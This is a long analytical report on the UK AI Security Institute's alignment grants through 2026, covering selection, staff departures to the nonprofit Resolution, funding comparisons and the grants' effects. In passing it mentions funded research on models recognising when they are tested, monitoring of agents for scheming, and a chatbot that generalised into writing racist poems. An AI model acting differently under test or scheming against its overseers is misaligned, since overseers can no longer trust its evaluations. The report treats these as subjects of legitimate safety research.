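Suppose, to simplify, that two valleys are equally deep but one takes up nine times as much space. An optimiser that follows such a distribution would be in the larger valley about nine times out of ten. The team wants to find out whether it can steer training towards "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". But simpler solutions often take up more space, because more combinations of settings produce them, so the predictable outcome could be the misaligned one. The researchers would then have to change the landscape or the rules of motion to favour the other valley, and they would first need a way to tell which valley contained the aligned solution.

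The team will test ECD at a meaningful scale, along with a technical change to the attention blocks of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Attention blocks compare lists of numbers to determine which parts of a text the model uses when it processes each word. Rotating the lists together leaves the comparison unchanged, so training can waste computation moving between different settings that do the same thing. The project's title includes "symmetry breaking", so the planned change probably removes some of this freedom to rotate. The team will measure whether the change speeds up training and improves the model, then examine whether predictability gives researchers any practical control over the result.

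To adopt ECD, a developer would have to replace the optimiser in its main training runs, and also change part of the model's design if the attention results were good. These runs are extremely expensive, so a company would want to see ECD match its current optimiser on steadily larger models before switching. A university team can run only the smaller of these tests, even with free cloud credits.

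On the other hand, this is the only one of the three projects that might appeal to a developer for purely commercial reasons. If ECD trains better models in less time, companies will want it whether or not it makes the models safer. A developer could adopt the method without ever using it to steer a model. This trade-off made Irving uneasy about safety work inside companies, and it can arise just as easily with a public grant.

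### Where selection shaped the research

The institute influenced the research before it spent any money by requiring applicants to choose one of its research areas and explain why their problem was relevant to its priorities. In its notice, the ELLIS Institute presents the funded work on test awareness as a direct answer to the programme's two main questions, and lists six of the programme's research topics that the project will advance. The project's three lead researchers already ran groups on AI safety or closely related subjects, so the grant may have changed how they described their plans more than what they planned to do.

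ECD is a general optimisation method. The funded project studies whether researchers can use it to steer training towards safer solutions, which is the kind of alignment work the institute hoped to get by restating alignment problems for people in other fields. But half of the planned work is on speed and performance, and would make sense in an ordinary machine learning project.

The criteria called for an original project, a realistic plan and a team with a record of relevant work. They suit established professors who want to apply a familiar method to a new problem, and several of the known grant holders fit that description. Newcomers find them harder to meet. The institute told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered similar work, and PhD students could lead a project only if their university employed them.

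Actionability was the criterion that affected developers most directly. Applicants had to consider how their research fitted the needs of industry or regulators. Shortlisted teams then worked with the institute's staff to refine their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to the result they wanted. For Bergemann and Morris, the steps might be a theorem about memory, an experiment with commercial models, and then a developer limiting what its agents remember. Writing out the steps can reveal a missing one, such as the experiment, while there is still time to budget for it.

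But applicants could meet the criterion by explaining how they would publish their findings or share them with the right people. UK AISI did not require a developer to say it wanted the results, or even that it would read them. A letter from an engineer at Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have been better evidence of demand than any theory of change. Requiring one, though, would in effect have let companies choose the projects, and they would probably have passed over the unusual ideas that OpenAI said it wanted outsiders to explore.

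Staff influenced the proposals in most detail during the revisions. Sponsors could comment on a project's scope, methods, risks and budget, and they checked the final version before the applicants submitted it. They could stay involved after the award, typically through monthly calls. This advice would be very useful to an economist who has never trained a model. It also meant that the panel judged proposals that staff had already helped to improve, which may be another reason why so many succeeded.

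The finished proposals alone don't show how much the staff changed, but comparing them with the original outlines would, and the institute holds both. If the revisions mostly clarified budgets and timetables, the 60 projects are largely what their researchers already wanted to do. If they changed the research questions, the institute had more influence over the projects than its published agenda suggests.

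## May to December 2026: departures from the alignment team and no second round

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute named the first grant holders and said that applications for the next round would open that summer. The UK government said the same in its press release. The round did not open that summer. By then, the institute's chief scientist and several members of its alignment team had left to start their own organisation.

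### From a summer round to no round

Geoffrey Irving announced in May that he would soon move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a nonprofit for alignment research. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he called his work at the institute his favourite job to date and said he had mixed feelings about leaving. He planned to stay on as an adviser.

The nonprofit launched in June as Sequent and later became Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described it as a merger of researchers from the institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory. The founders from the institute were Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, who had presented the plan to organise alignment research around safety cases. Resolution said that more of the alignment team were joining them. The size of that team does not appear to be public, so it is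 hard to say how much of it remained.

In July Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. The firm part is worth about £81 million, three times the Alignment Project's first round. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, the same amount of time the Alignment Project had given applicants to write an outline.

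By August, UK AISI had put a notice on the Alignment Project's website saying that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute expected to run other academic grant programmes and told readers to watch its grants page. It also left open the possibility that the coalition of funders would consider larger projects in future.

As of May, the AI Security Institute's grants page listed only the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund, both long closed to applications. The institute appears to have opened no funding calls since. If the promised academic grants resemble the Challenge Fund, decisions will be quick. In its later terms for that fund, the institute allowed two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two for the full application and four for a decision, so applicants could expect an answer in roughly ten weeks instead of the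 original 30. But the fund's largest grant was £200,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum.

The institute has given no public reason for dropping the summer round, and no one, including the founders of Resolution, seems to have linked that decision to the departures. The timing makes a link plausible. The first round had taken a lot of staff time, and a team that had just lost some of its most experienced members might well have hesitated to run another.

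A lack of money is an equally plausible explanation. The first round had probably used all of the £27 million, so a second needed new contributions. The government was also breaking up the institute's parent department in July, which made it a bad time to launch an international competition. Any of these could have prevented a second round on its own, and more than one could easily have contributed.

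### Why the founders chose a nonprofit

None of the founders' published reasons is a complaint about working for the government. Irving wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways eased because officials gave the institute more freedom as it produced results. The founding statement, *Alignment is not on track*, devotes much more space to why the founders did not join an AI company.

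One reason was that they "might need to yell". They hope to find methods that work but may find only evidence that alignment is very hard, and they thought it would be easier to say so loudly from outside. They also believed that safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that anyone who joined to try something else would soon end up working on more urgent problems.

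Irving explained the technical side of this disagreement in an interview with Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded on 29 June. He thinks the companies rely too much on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. His example was Sparrow, a chatbot project at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained the model to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did this fairly well. They then taught it to write poetry, and it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving expects a much larger jump when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the companies' evidence comes from before that jump.

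Sparrow is an old and weak model by 2026 standards, and Irving accepted that better models generalise better. He claimed only that developers should not depend on this as heavily as they do. That is a good reason to want research from outside the companies, but not a reason for it to happen outside government too.

The founders' argument for a large organisation comes closer to an explanation. They wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers train frontier models, and that doing so within two or three years would take far more engineering than a small group could manage. They aim to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. They also want to automate much of the research by using AI models to suggest and test ideas, prove theorems and run experiments, which requires buying a great deal of computing power. They cited recent improvements in coding agents,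 and an AI system's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, as evidence that this had become feasible. They were not confident that automation would work in time.

This is nearly the opposite of the Alignment Project's design. The institute had divided the alignment problem into pieces so that specialists who had never met could work on them separately, whereas Resolution's founders want the specialists in the same building. They argue that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrives in a few years, there will be very few exchanges. A theory of debate, for example, is useless if ordinary training never reaches the equilibrium it describes, so people who study debate need to talk constantly to people who study training.

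The two plans can coexist, and the founders wrote that academics are best placed to solve some of the problems. A separate team can prove a theorem, but somebody then has to combine it with everyone else's results and turn it into something a developer could run. The Alignment Project had no obvious provision for that beyond the institute's own staff, and some of the people who knew the project best decided to build an organisation to do this work.

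### What Irving thought government was good for

Irving's view of independent research changed while he was at the institute. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power. He now considers that view "a bad take". Some work needs full access to a frontier model, but people inside companies easily come to think it is the only work that matters.

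He also concluded that some of the institute's work is valuable because it happens inside government, and some because the institute is an independent organisation with talented staff. Testing whether models can help with biological weapons is in the first group, since it depends on cooperation with national security agencies. Alignment theory seems to be in the second, and can move to Berkeley without losing much of its value.

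His own job had moved in the other direction. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, but by the end he spent about 80% across most of the institute's research teams and only 20% on alignment. His examples of how technical work had influenced policy were the wording of the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit and the institute's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model. He did not mention the grants, probably mainly because most of the Alignment Project's teams had been at work for a few months at most.

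He told Reed that the institute's main advantages over a company were its closeness to national security agencies, policymakers and other governments. He said that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, and that the institute could present its own findings to a foreign ministry alongside those of nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which also evaluate AI models, and get a better hearing than the nonprofits would alone. Asked what the institute should do next, he named tests of dangerous capabilities, work on protective measures and policy advice, but did not mention funding other people's research.

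### What grant holders kept

The first grant holders probably kept most of what they had won. Their money comes under funding agreements with their employers, and there is no sign that any funder has withdrawn. The cloud credits do not depend on who works at the institute, and staff had finished helping the teams shape their proposals before the awards.

The promise of advice during the project is less secure. In February the UK government offered teams "ongoing academic mentorship from AISI's own leading scientists", and Irving was the most senior of those scientists. UK AISI was still advertising this mentorship in August, after the departures, so it evidently meant to continue it. Since there appears to be no public record of which staff member supported which project, outsiders cannot tell how many teams had to start again with a new mentor.

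Losing a mentor would affect some grantees more than others. The researchers in Tübingen already ran groups on AI safety and could manage without one. The economists at Yale and MIT, or a physicist testing a new optimiser, have more use for someone who can warn them that a convenient assumption is false for real models. A replacement could do that after a few months of learning the project, but some of the grants last only a year.

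Advisers at the institute also have contacts that most academics lack. They test unreleased models and talk to the companies' safety teams, so they can tell an engineer at OpenAI that a funded result is worth reading. Probably few of the 60 teams have a partner at a frontier developer, so a team may lose its best route to one when its adviser leaves. Resolution could eventually provide another route if the companies come to trust it. Its founders expect to have to invest heavily in security before developers share their most advanced models.

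Resolution may help some grant holders in other ways. It plans to research debate, AI systems like LawZero's Scientist AI, incentive design, and estimates of how often rare failures occur, and there is a funded project on each. Part of its money is for small grants to researchers elsewhere. But it will also compete for experienced staff, and its founders admitted that they may worsen a shortage that already limits the field. They do not plan to train people early in their careers, which leaves that job to universities, including those that hold the grants.

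People without a grant lost more, because anyone who had spent the spring preparing a better proposal for the promised second round could not submit it. Funded teams will have a similar problem when their grants end, because those with promising results will need to find another funder.

The institute continued its alignment research. In October its homepage still listed alignment among the solutions it was working on, along with safeguards and control. Two of the eight openings on its job board that month were in alignment. One was to lead work on the risks of AI agents within the alignment team, and the other was on an alignment "red team", which looks for ways a model might be misaligned. The institute was also inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors. Neither alignment job was obviously for a theorist. This is consistent with the institute concentrating on testing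 models and leaving more of the theory to others, though two advertisements are weak evidence of a change in direction.

### The October package

On 24 October the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) had put the government's total backing at £360 million, so the new money would add a third. The Treasury did not say how many years it covers. Over two years, it would almost double the institute's reported annual budget of £66 million, and over four, it would add £30 million a year.

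The Treasury did not mention grants when describing this money. "Research" could include them, since the institute has always treated grants as part of its research effort, and £120 million could easily pay for another round as large as the first. But ministers clearly labelled money for outsiders elsewhere in the package. They set aside £25 million for a challenge fund for British companies working on AI and cybersecurity, which has no stated connection with the institute's own Challenge Fund, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) also listed a £15 million AI challenge prize. So ministers would probably have advertised a second Alignment Project if they had planned one. The emphasis on standards matches Narayan's remarks twelve days earlier, which gave the institute a significant role in shaping them before Britain's G20 presidency.

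OpenAI and Anthropic also appeared in the package, but as supporters of a different organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is giving it £100 million. OpenAI will provide computing and model credits worth £100 million and access to its most capable relevant models, while Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that none of the companies' contributions are in cash.

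The nominal value of OpenAI's contribution to the laboratory is almost 18 times the £5.6 million it gave the Alignment Project. The real difference is smaller because credits, like those from AWS, are worth less than the same sum in cash. The credits also bring in scientists and public health agencies as regular users.

The laboratory will nevertheless get access to models that the companies do not make available to everyone, which the Alignment Project did not offer its grant holders. Many alignment researchers want to know how the most capable models behave, so they could have used that access at least as well as biologists. The companies apparently found it easier to offer access for a project that applies their models to disease than for one that looks for faults in them, although the government may have asked for different things. The laboratory's published plans do not require either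 company to change how it trains or releases its models.

### Should the institute fund research at all?

In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that the institute should concentrate on work that only it can do and avoid "becoming a research funder". They made the point in a single sentence, on the grounds that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. The institute had already made at least 80 grants by then, so in practice they were advising it to stop making grants.

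They wanted the institute to stay interested in other people's research. They suggested that it choose one or more neglected problems, such as verifying what AI developers are doing or tracing the actions of AI agents, and draw up a research agenda with ARIA. The institute would help to set priorities and lend its technical teams. ARIA, which exists to fund ambitious research, would presumably handle most of the money.

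The events of 2026 give this some support. The institute does work that nobody else can easily do. In April, as The Star reported, it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, and it published its findings within six days of the model's announcement. The Alignment Project drew on the same small pool of experts. If all 60 teams had the monthly calls that the institute described as typical, its staff would hold 60 calls a month. An institute with more than 100 technical staff has enough time for that, but only a few of those people can judge a proof about debate, and some of them have now left.

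Still, handing the grants to ARIA would save less of that time than it seems. Experts were needed mostly to decide which problems mattered, recognise good proposals and advise the teams. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would have the institute's staff keep doing much of this on ARIA's behalf. ARIA could take over the contracts, budgets and payments, which never required an alignment researcher.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also describe an episode that strengthens the case for grants more than they acknowledge. In September the White House asked the frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute did not regain access for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute needs to be useful in ways that do not depend on early access. Funding research is one of those ways, because a request to developers would not have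 stopped a team in Tübingen from studying how models recognise tests.

The main argument for the institute as a funder is that its staff learn from testing where current safeguards fail, often before the public does, and can direct money to those problems while they still matter. A general research council would have to get this information from others. The institute can also take a funded result to foreign governments that might ignore the same paper from a university. Public money also gives a neglected subject some standing, which may matter almost as much as the grant to a young mathematician deciding whether to enter the field. In 2025, Transformer called the Alignment Project's launch an endorsement of alignment as a legitimate and urgent problem.

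Resolution's success in raising money weakens the argument that public grants are needed because nobody else would pay for alignment theory on this scale. But it strengthens the case for public grants as an alternative source of funding, because Resolution's only funder for now is Coefficient Giving, which was already the largest in the field. If Coefficient Giving's staff misjudge an idea, a researcher needs somewhere else to apply, preferably somewhere that does not share their assumptions or depend on an AI company's profits.

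The institute should therefore probably keep choosing which research to fund and let another body run the competitions. The Systemic Safety Grants, which it ran with national research funders, came close to this arrangement. For alignment, the institute would still need a few people on its staff who can judge whether a theorem is useful or merely elegant. Three of the most likely candidates are now at Resolution.

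## What the grants had changed by December 2026 among academics and nonprofits

By December 2026 the institute had awarded at least 80 grants, but few publications had a visible connection with any of them. At least four papers, reports or pieces of formal evidence either credit a grant or come from a funded team on its funded subject. Three come from the Systemic Safety Grants: the study of how well AI models identify where photographs were taken, the Turing Institute's report on false information in crises, and the evidence its team gave to Meta's Oversight Board. The fourth is a paper from the Alignment Project. None of the four comes from the Challenge Fund, which still has no public list of awards.

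Four is a minimum, because academic work often appears a year or more after a grant ends, and researchers don't always credit a funder in a way that a search will find. The systemic projects were due to finish only in February 2026, and most Alignment Project teams had been working for less than ten months. The institute could give a much better figure from the teams' milestone reports, but it appears to have published no list of outputs for any of the three schemes.

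The Alignment Project paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), came out in September. Midtraining comes between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and the final training that shapes how it answers. In alignment midtraining, developers use this stage to teach the model how it ought to behave, for example with documents that describe its intended values. The researchers cite related work that OpenAI published in March and Anthropic in May, so publicly funded outsiders were examining the approach within months of the companies' own reports, a speed few academic grants match. AI models carried out experiments under the researchers' supervision and drafted much of the appendices.

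The same paper also credits a grant from Coefficient Giving and doesn't say how the two funders divided the cost. Perhaps neither grant would have been enough alone. It is just as possible that Coefficient Giving would have paid for everything, and that the institute's money freed part of that funder's budget for another project. The same uncertainty applies to the geolocation study, which had a second public funder. Two of the four outputs therefore had another source of support.

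Other effects are harder to count. The ELLIS Institute said its grant would pay for five full-time researchers, but some of them may already have worked in the three groups that share the money. The AI Security Institute listed collaboration between disciplines among the main aims of the Systemic Safety Grants, and seven of the 20 projects on its list involve more than one organisation. At King's College London, for instance, Caitlin Bentley is working with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics on the skills people need to build safe AI-controlled machinery. Some of these partnerships could be older than the grants.

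### Who was new to the field

The ten Alignment Project grants identified earlier, together with an eleventh, give some idea of how many newcomers the programme recruited. The eleventh went to Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University and Alex Smolin to study misalignment and trust in the design of human-AI interactions, according to the Toulouse School of Economics notice *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

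The table groups these eleven by the researchers' previous work, as described in the announcements and funders' records. The boundaries are rough, and the middle group may include people who had already done some safety research.

| Background before the grant | Grant holders | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one lead already in AI safety or funded for it | LawZero; the Tübingen team; Silverstein and Ganguli | 3 |
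| Machine learning, statistics or related fields | Jin; Kong; Jiang; Van Roy; Duchi with Van Roy and Johari | 5 |
| Economics or physics | Bergemann and Morris; Smolin and Dworczak; Kahn | 3 |

Silverstein and Ganguli's project applies ideas from physics to the training of AI. The institute may have recruited Silverstein to alignment research, but Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had already paid Ganguli to work on it. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Ganguli among the recipients of a $16.6 million round in April 2022 for research on interpretability and other alignment problems.

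Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto is a better example of what the institute hoped for. Theories of how AI learns often rely on very simple models of data, while real text is too messy for anyone to know exactly what produced it. Brooks reported that Kahn proposes to use simulated data from high-energy physics. Researchers choose the simulation's parameters, so they can check whether a model has learned them and how its learning changes with scale. Kahn, a particle physicist, probably wouldn't have proposed this to an alignment funder unless one had asked for it.

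Zhijing Jin, also in Toronto, plans to use game theory to prove limits on how badly several AI agents can behave when they work together. The grants may have brought Jin, Kong and Jiang closer to safety research. That is a smaller change than bringing them into AI research, where all three already held research chairs, but it could still be worth paying for.

Eleven well-publicised projects out of 60 are too few to show how many grant holders were newcomers. A reader could check by looking up what each person on the institute's full list published before the scheme opened.

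Researchers with systemic grants made a different sort of change, keeping their subject and adding AI to it. A centre for legal technology at Ulster University is studying AI in judicial decisions, and the workplace safety regulator's scientists are studying AI at hazardous sites. Many people who study courts or factories would have started thinking about AI in 2025 anyway, so some of this work would probably have happened without the grants, though perhaps later and with less attention to what could go wrong.

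A better test of additionality would track the applicants who narrowly missed out. The institute turned down 41 shortlisted proposals for the Alignment Project and 62 for the Systemic Safety Grants, and some of them must have been almost as good as the ones it funded. The grants added little if most of those teams do the same research with other funding, and a lot if they drop it. Nobody could run this test properly before 2027 or 2028, and it would need the names of the unsuccessful applicants, which only the institute has.

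### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The best evidence on whether money redirects researchers comes from American medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. NIH lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls on subjects it wants more people to study. Myers used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist towards a new topic.

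The data covered 2002 to 2009, according to ACSH, a science advocacy group. Myers measured how closely applicants' earlier work resembled the aims of each call. A larger sum attracts more rivals, which lowers everyone's chance of winning and puts some people off, so simply comparing large calls with small ones would have been misleading. Myers instead used a model in which scientists consider the likely competition when deciding whether to apply. Myers also grouped applications by disease, scientific field and year to estimate what would have happened without the funding.

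In an early version of the study, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published version omits that figure but still describes the costs of switching as large.

The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) summarises a finding that scientists were somewhat more likely to apply when a call offered more money, but much more likely to apply when it resembled their existing work. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

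An extra $1 million is about £750,000 at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project. A Systemic Safety Grant paid at most £200,000 over 12 months, about a quarter of that. The Alignment Project's average grant of at most £450,000 is also less than £750,000, even if a team spends it all in a year. Its largest awards, at £1 million, would cover one year but not two.

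The gap is wider still for someone deciding whether to apply, because most applicants win nothing. The £27 million spread over more than 800 applications gives each an expected value of less than £34,000. For the systemic grants, the figure is at most about £13,000. ACSH describes NIH's targeted grants as typically worth $2 million to $3 million over four years, with a one in five chance of success, so an applicant could expect roughly £300,000 to £450,000. If scientists hesitated to change direction for that amount, they were very unlikely to do so for a tenth of it.

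Medical research is an imperfect comparison, because a biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, new samples and months of work before the first result, while an economist who turns to AI can start with the same mathematics and a laptop. Applying to the Alignment Project also took little work, since applicants only had to submit a short outline at the first stage. That probably explains why so many people applied despite the poor odds, but it makes the number of applications weak evidence that anyone had changed their plans.

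The institute also addressed this difficulty by restating alignment problems in the terms of other fields, which brought the problems closer to researchers' existing work instead of paying researchers to move further from it. This is much cheaper, and it may also lead to better research. Hill, Yin and colleagues examined millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had, an effect they called the "pivot penalty". A game theorist who works on a game between an AI system and its overseer should face a smaller penalty than one who tries to learn machine learning from scratch.

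But a small move may change very little. An economist can replace "worker" with "AI system" in a familiar model, publish the result and return to other subjects when the money ends. The pressure to do this is strongest in a one-year project, because the grant is nearly over by the time a newcomer has learned which assumptions are unrealistic for AI. Seed grants of this kind are therefore better suited to researchers already close to the problem, like the geolocation team, than to outsiders.

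Larger grants can pay to hire people who have not yet chosen a subject, which Myers's result makes more attractive. The American Economic Association stresses that redirecting scientists is costly once they have begun their careers. A doctoral student or new postdoctoral researcher has less to give up than a professor of 55. The Alignment Project did little to favour applications from such people, but a professor who wins £450,000 can employ several of them, and they may still be working on alignment long after the professor has moved to another subject.

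Flexible funding could also help. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests that capacity-building grants with room to adapt may let researchers follow promising new directions. The AI Security Institute pays monthly against agreed milestones, which protects public money but suits projects whose course is already clear.

However, Myers found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, and that this possibly more than made up for the extra cost. The Alignment Project attracted some well-known researchers, and a theorem by Bergemann and Morris will probably get more attention from economists than the same theorem by a less famous pair.

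### A smaller share of a growing field

In 2026 Coefficient Giving promised one nonprofit, Resolution, nine times its own total 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight. The table compares some of the main sources of money for AI safety research. The sums cover different periods, so they show rough scale and don't rank annual budgets.

| Funder | Recipient or programme | Amount | Approximate value in pounds |
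|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $108 million, plus a conditional $52 million | £81 million, plus £39 million |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | £59 million |
| UK AI Security Institute and co-funders | Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | £27 million |
| Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others | FAR.AI, commitments made in 2025 | More than $30 million | More than £22 million |
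| UK AI Security Institute | Systemic Safety Grants | At most £4 million | At most £4 million |
| AI Safety Fund | One group of 11 grant holders | More than $5 million | More than £3.7 million |
| Canada | Its share of the Alignment Project | Up to C$1 million pledged | Up to £0.55 million |

Coefficient Giving's firm commitment to Resolution is larger than the first round of the Alignment Project, the systemic grants, the AI Safety Fund awards and FAR.AI's 2025 fundraising combined. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a governance team and train at least 20 fellows annually, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The Alignment Project awarded slightly more money than FAR.AI raised, but divided it among 60 teams. Most of those teams can offer people a contract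 for a year or two rather than the career in safety research that FAR.AI can offer.

The companies' outside grants are modest by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, supports the AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes awards averaging about £340,000, not far below the Alignment Project's average. One went to Apollo Research for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming, and another to the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project was more than the total of those awards.

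Britain, through the institute and ARIA, appears to provide far more public funding than Australia or Canada. Australia has not disclosed how much it contributes to the Alignment Project, and Canada's contribution is about the size of one average grant. CIFAR also gave more than C$1 million in March 2026 to projects on the social side of AI safety.

Because so much money is available elsewhere, the institute's grants are more likely to go to people who could have found support anyway. The exceptions are people the other funders don't know or wouldn't think of, such as Kahn or Smolin. The grants to them probably made the most difference for the money.

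### Does government backing make a subject respectable?

On the Alignment Project's website, UK AISI presents the project's coalition as evidence of "a growing global consensus" that alignment is among the most urgent technical problems. In February 2026, the British government wrote that the project would help leading researchers "shape the direction of the field". If government funding makes alignment respectable, the effects could extend far beyond the 60 grants. A mathematics department might hire an alignment researcher, or a doctoral student might choose alignment over a topic that is safer for their career.

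There are some weak signs of this. Researchers at 466 institutions applied, and universities such as Stanford and Toulouse announced their awards. But universities announce most grants, and academics who need money will consider many subjects. Better evidence would be a department using its own funds to create a permanent post in alignment research, but no such case appears to be public.

The timing also makes it hard to credit Britain. Transformer noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the Alignment Project opened, and described the British scheme as "yet another" endorsement. By then Bengio and other prominent scientists had been warning about advanced AI for more than two years.

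*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of how governments oversee AI, rates the institute's legitimacy as "strained" because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. This is a reasonable complaint about a public body that examines powerful companies, but it matters much less to a physicist with a grant, who wants to know whether the reviewers were competent and whether colleagues will take the work seriously. The name of Goldwasser, a celebrated cryptographer on the advisory board, may have done more than the government's to persuade those colleagues.

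The changes of mandate could still do some damage here. A researcher who saw the institute drop education and employment as headings within five months might reasonably wonder how long alignment would remain a priority.

### Whether one agenda narrows the field

Early reactions to the Alignment Project suggest that concern about its agenda being too broad was at least as common as concern that its detailed list of questions may draw people away from better ideas of their own. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad" and pointed to information theory, game theory and cognitive science. The post also said that £15 million did not seem huge.

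The known grants fit that description. They include work on auctions, particle physics and the statistics of rare disasters, few of which would have appeared on a typical list of AI safety projects five years earlier. ARIA has widened the range further. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, Safeguarded AI has paid for at least 18 theoretical projects, many in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, or in methods for proving that software meets its specification. These projects have little in common with debate or the study of test awareness.

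The midtraining paper is a small piece of evidence on the other side. UK AISI had said it deliberately chose areas the safety community underrated, but this team worked on a technique that OpenAI and Anthropic were already writing about. Independent checks of such techniques are useful, and companies may be slow to publish unflattering results. But if most funded teams did the same, the developers would set much of the academic agenda by publishing first.

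The concentration of funding threatens the variety of research more than the institute's list of questions does. Coefficient Giving backs Resolution, is one of FAR.AI's main supporters, and helped pay for the midtraining paper. By closing the Alignment Project to new applicants, the institute made the field more dependent on a single funder than it had been in 2025.

### What happens when a round is the only one

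As late as March 2026, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* told researchers to expect a second round of grants, which never opened. Whether this leaves any of them without funding depends largely on who they are.

Established professors will keep their jobs. Bergemann can return to auctions and Kahn to particle physics. Researchers who already belonged to the AI safety community can apply to Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences or the AI Safety Fund, where reviewers know their work. Canada's four teams may get a second year of funding from CIFAR.

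Newcomers who liked the subject and want to continue have a harder time. They have already made the switch whose cost Myers measured, but they may lack the contacts and publications to persuade a specialist funder. ARIA is an obvious place for theorists to try, but its open call under Safeguarded AI is for cybersecurity, and it marks at least seven of its own theoretical projects as closed, though some of those may have finished on schedule.

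The teams with Systemic Safety Grants are in a worse position, because most of the money in the table is for research on AI models. A group that studies how trade unions can train workers to recognise AI risks has little to offer Resolution or FAR.AI. It can go back to the research councils, where it will compete with other projects on employment. These teams were also the first to run out of money, in early 2026, with no sign of the larger second phase that the institute had planned.

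Postdoctoral researchers are the most exposed when a grant ends, though announcements seldom name them. A professor's grant often pays a postdoc who has moved to a new city or country for a contract of one or two years. If no further funding follows, the postdoc has to leave the field or find another job in it, and the employers with the most money are the AI companies.

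## What the grants had changed by December 2026 at the frontier developers

A postdoctoral researcher who joins OpenAI or Anthropic when a grant ends may change how the company tests its models without anyone citing a funded paper, and this effect would be hard to trace. The UK AI Security Institute has named the holders of its 60 alignment grants, but the people most likely to change employers are the junior researchers working for them. Most of these junior researchers were still mid-contract in December 2026.

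The best-documented moves that year involved people who didn't hold grants. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, took what the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic, which was unlikely to bring alignment techniques to the people who train models. Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues decided against joining a company and left the institute for a nonprofit. Two of the Alignment Project's advisers, Zico Kolter and Sydney Levine, had ties to OpenAI and Google DeepMind when the project launched. Either could mention a promising result to someone at those companies, but neither owed those ties to a grant.

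Being hired also doesn't guarantee influence. On 13 October former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Managers could like the research of a former grant holder in a safety team and still release the model.

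The AI Security Institute could collect much better evidence on this. It says it already expects Challenge Fund teams to report against "non-financial performance metrics". One of these could record where everyone paid by a grant works a year after it ends, and what they work on. The same information about shortlisted teams that missed out would provide a comparison.

### Looking for funded methods

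A developer that used a funded method might say so in a research paper, its safety framework (its policy for handling dangerous capabilities) or a system card (which describes a new model's tests and safeguards). A proper check would compare all such documents from 2026 with the work of at least 80 teams, as well as any Challenge Fund teams, whose names are not public. Without that comparison, there is no more support for saying that developers have ignored the grants than for saying that they have used them.

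Of the known results, the September paper on alignment midtraining is probably the most ready for a developer to use, because it tests a technique that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written about. A company that trains models this way could respond by changing some of its documents or adding a test, which is much easier than adopting a new optimiser. But the academics got the idea from the companies. Uptake would mean that a developer then changed its training because of the academics' findings, and three months is a short time for that to happen and become public.

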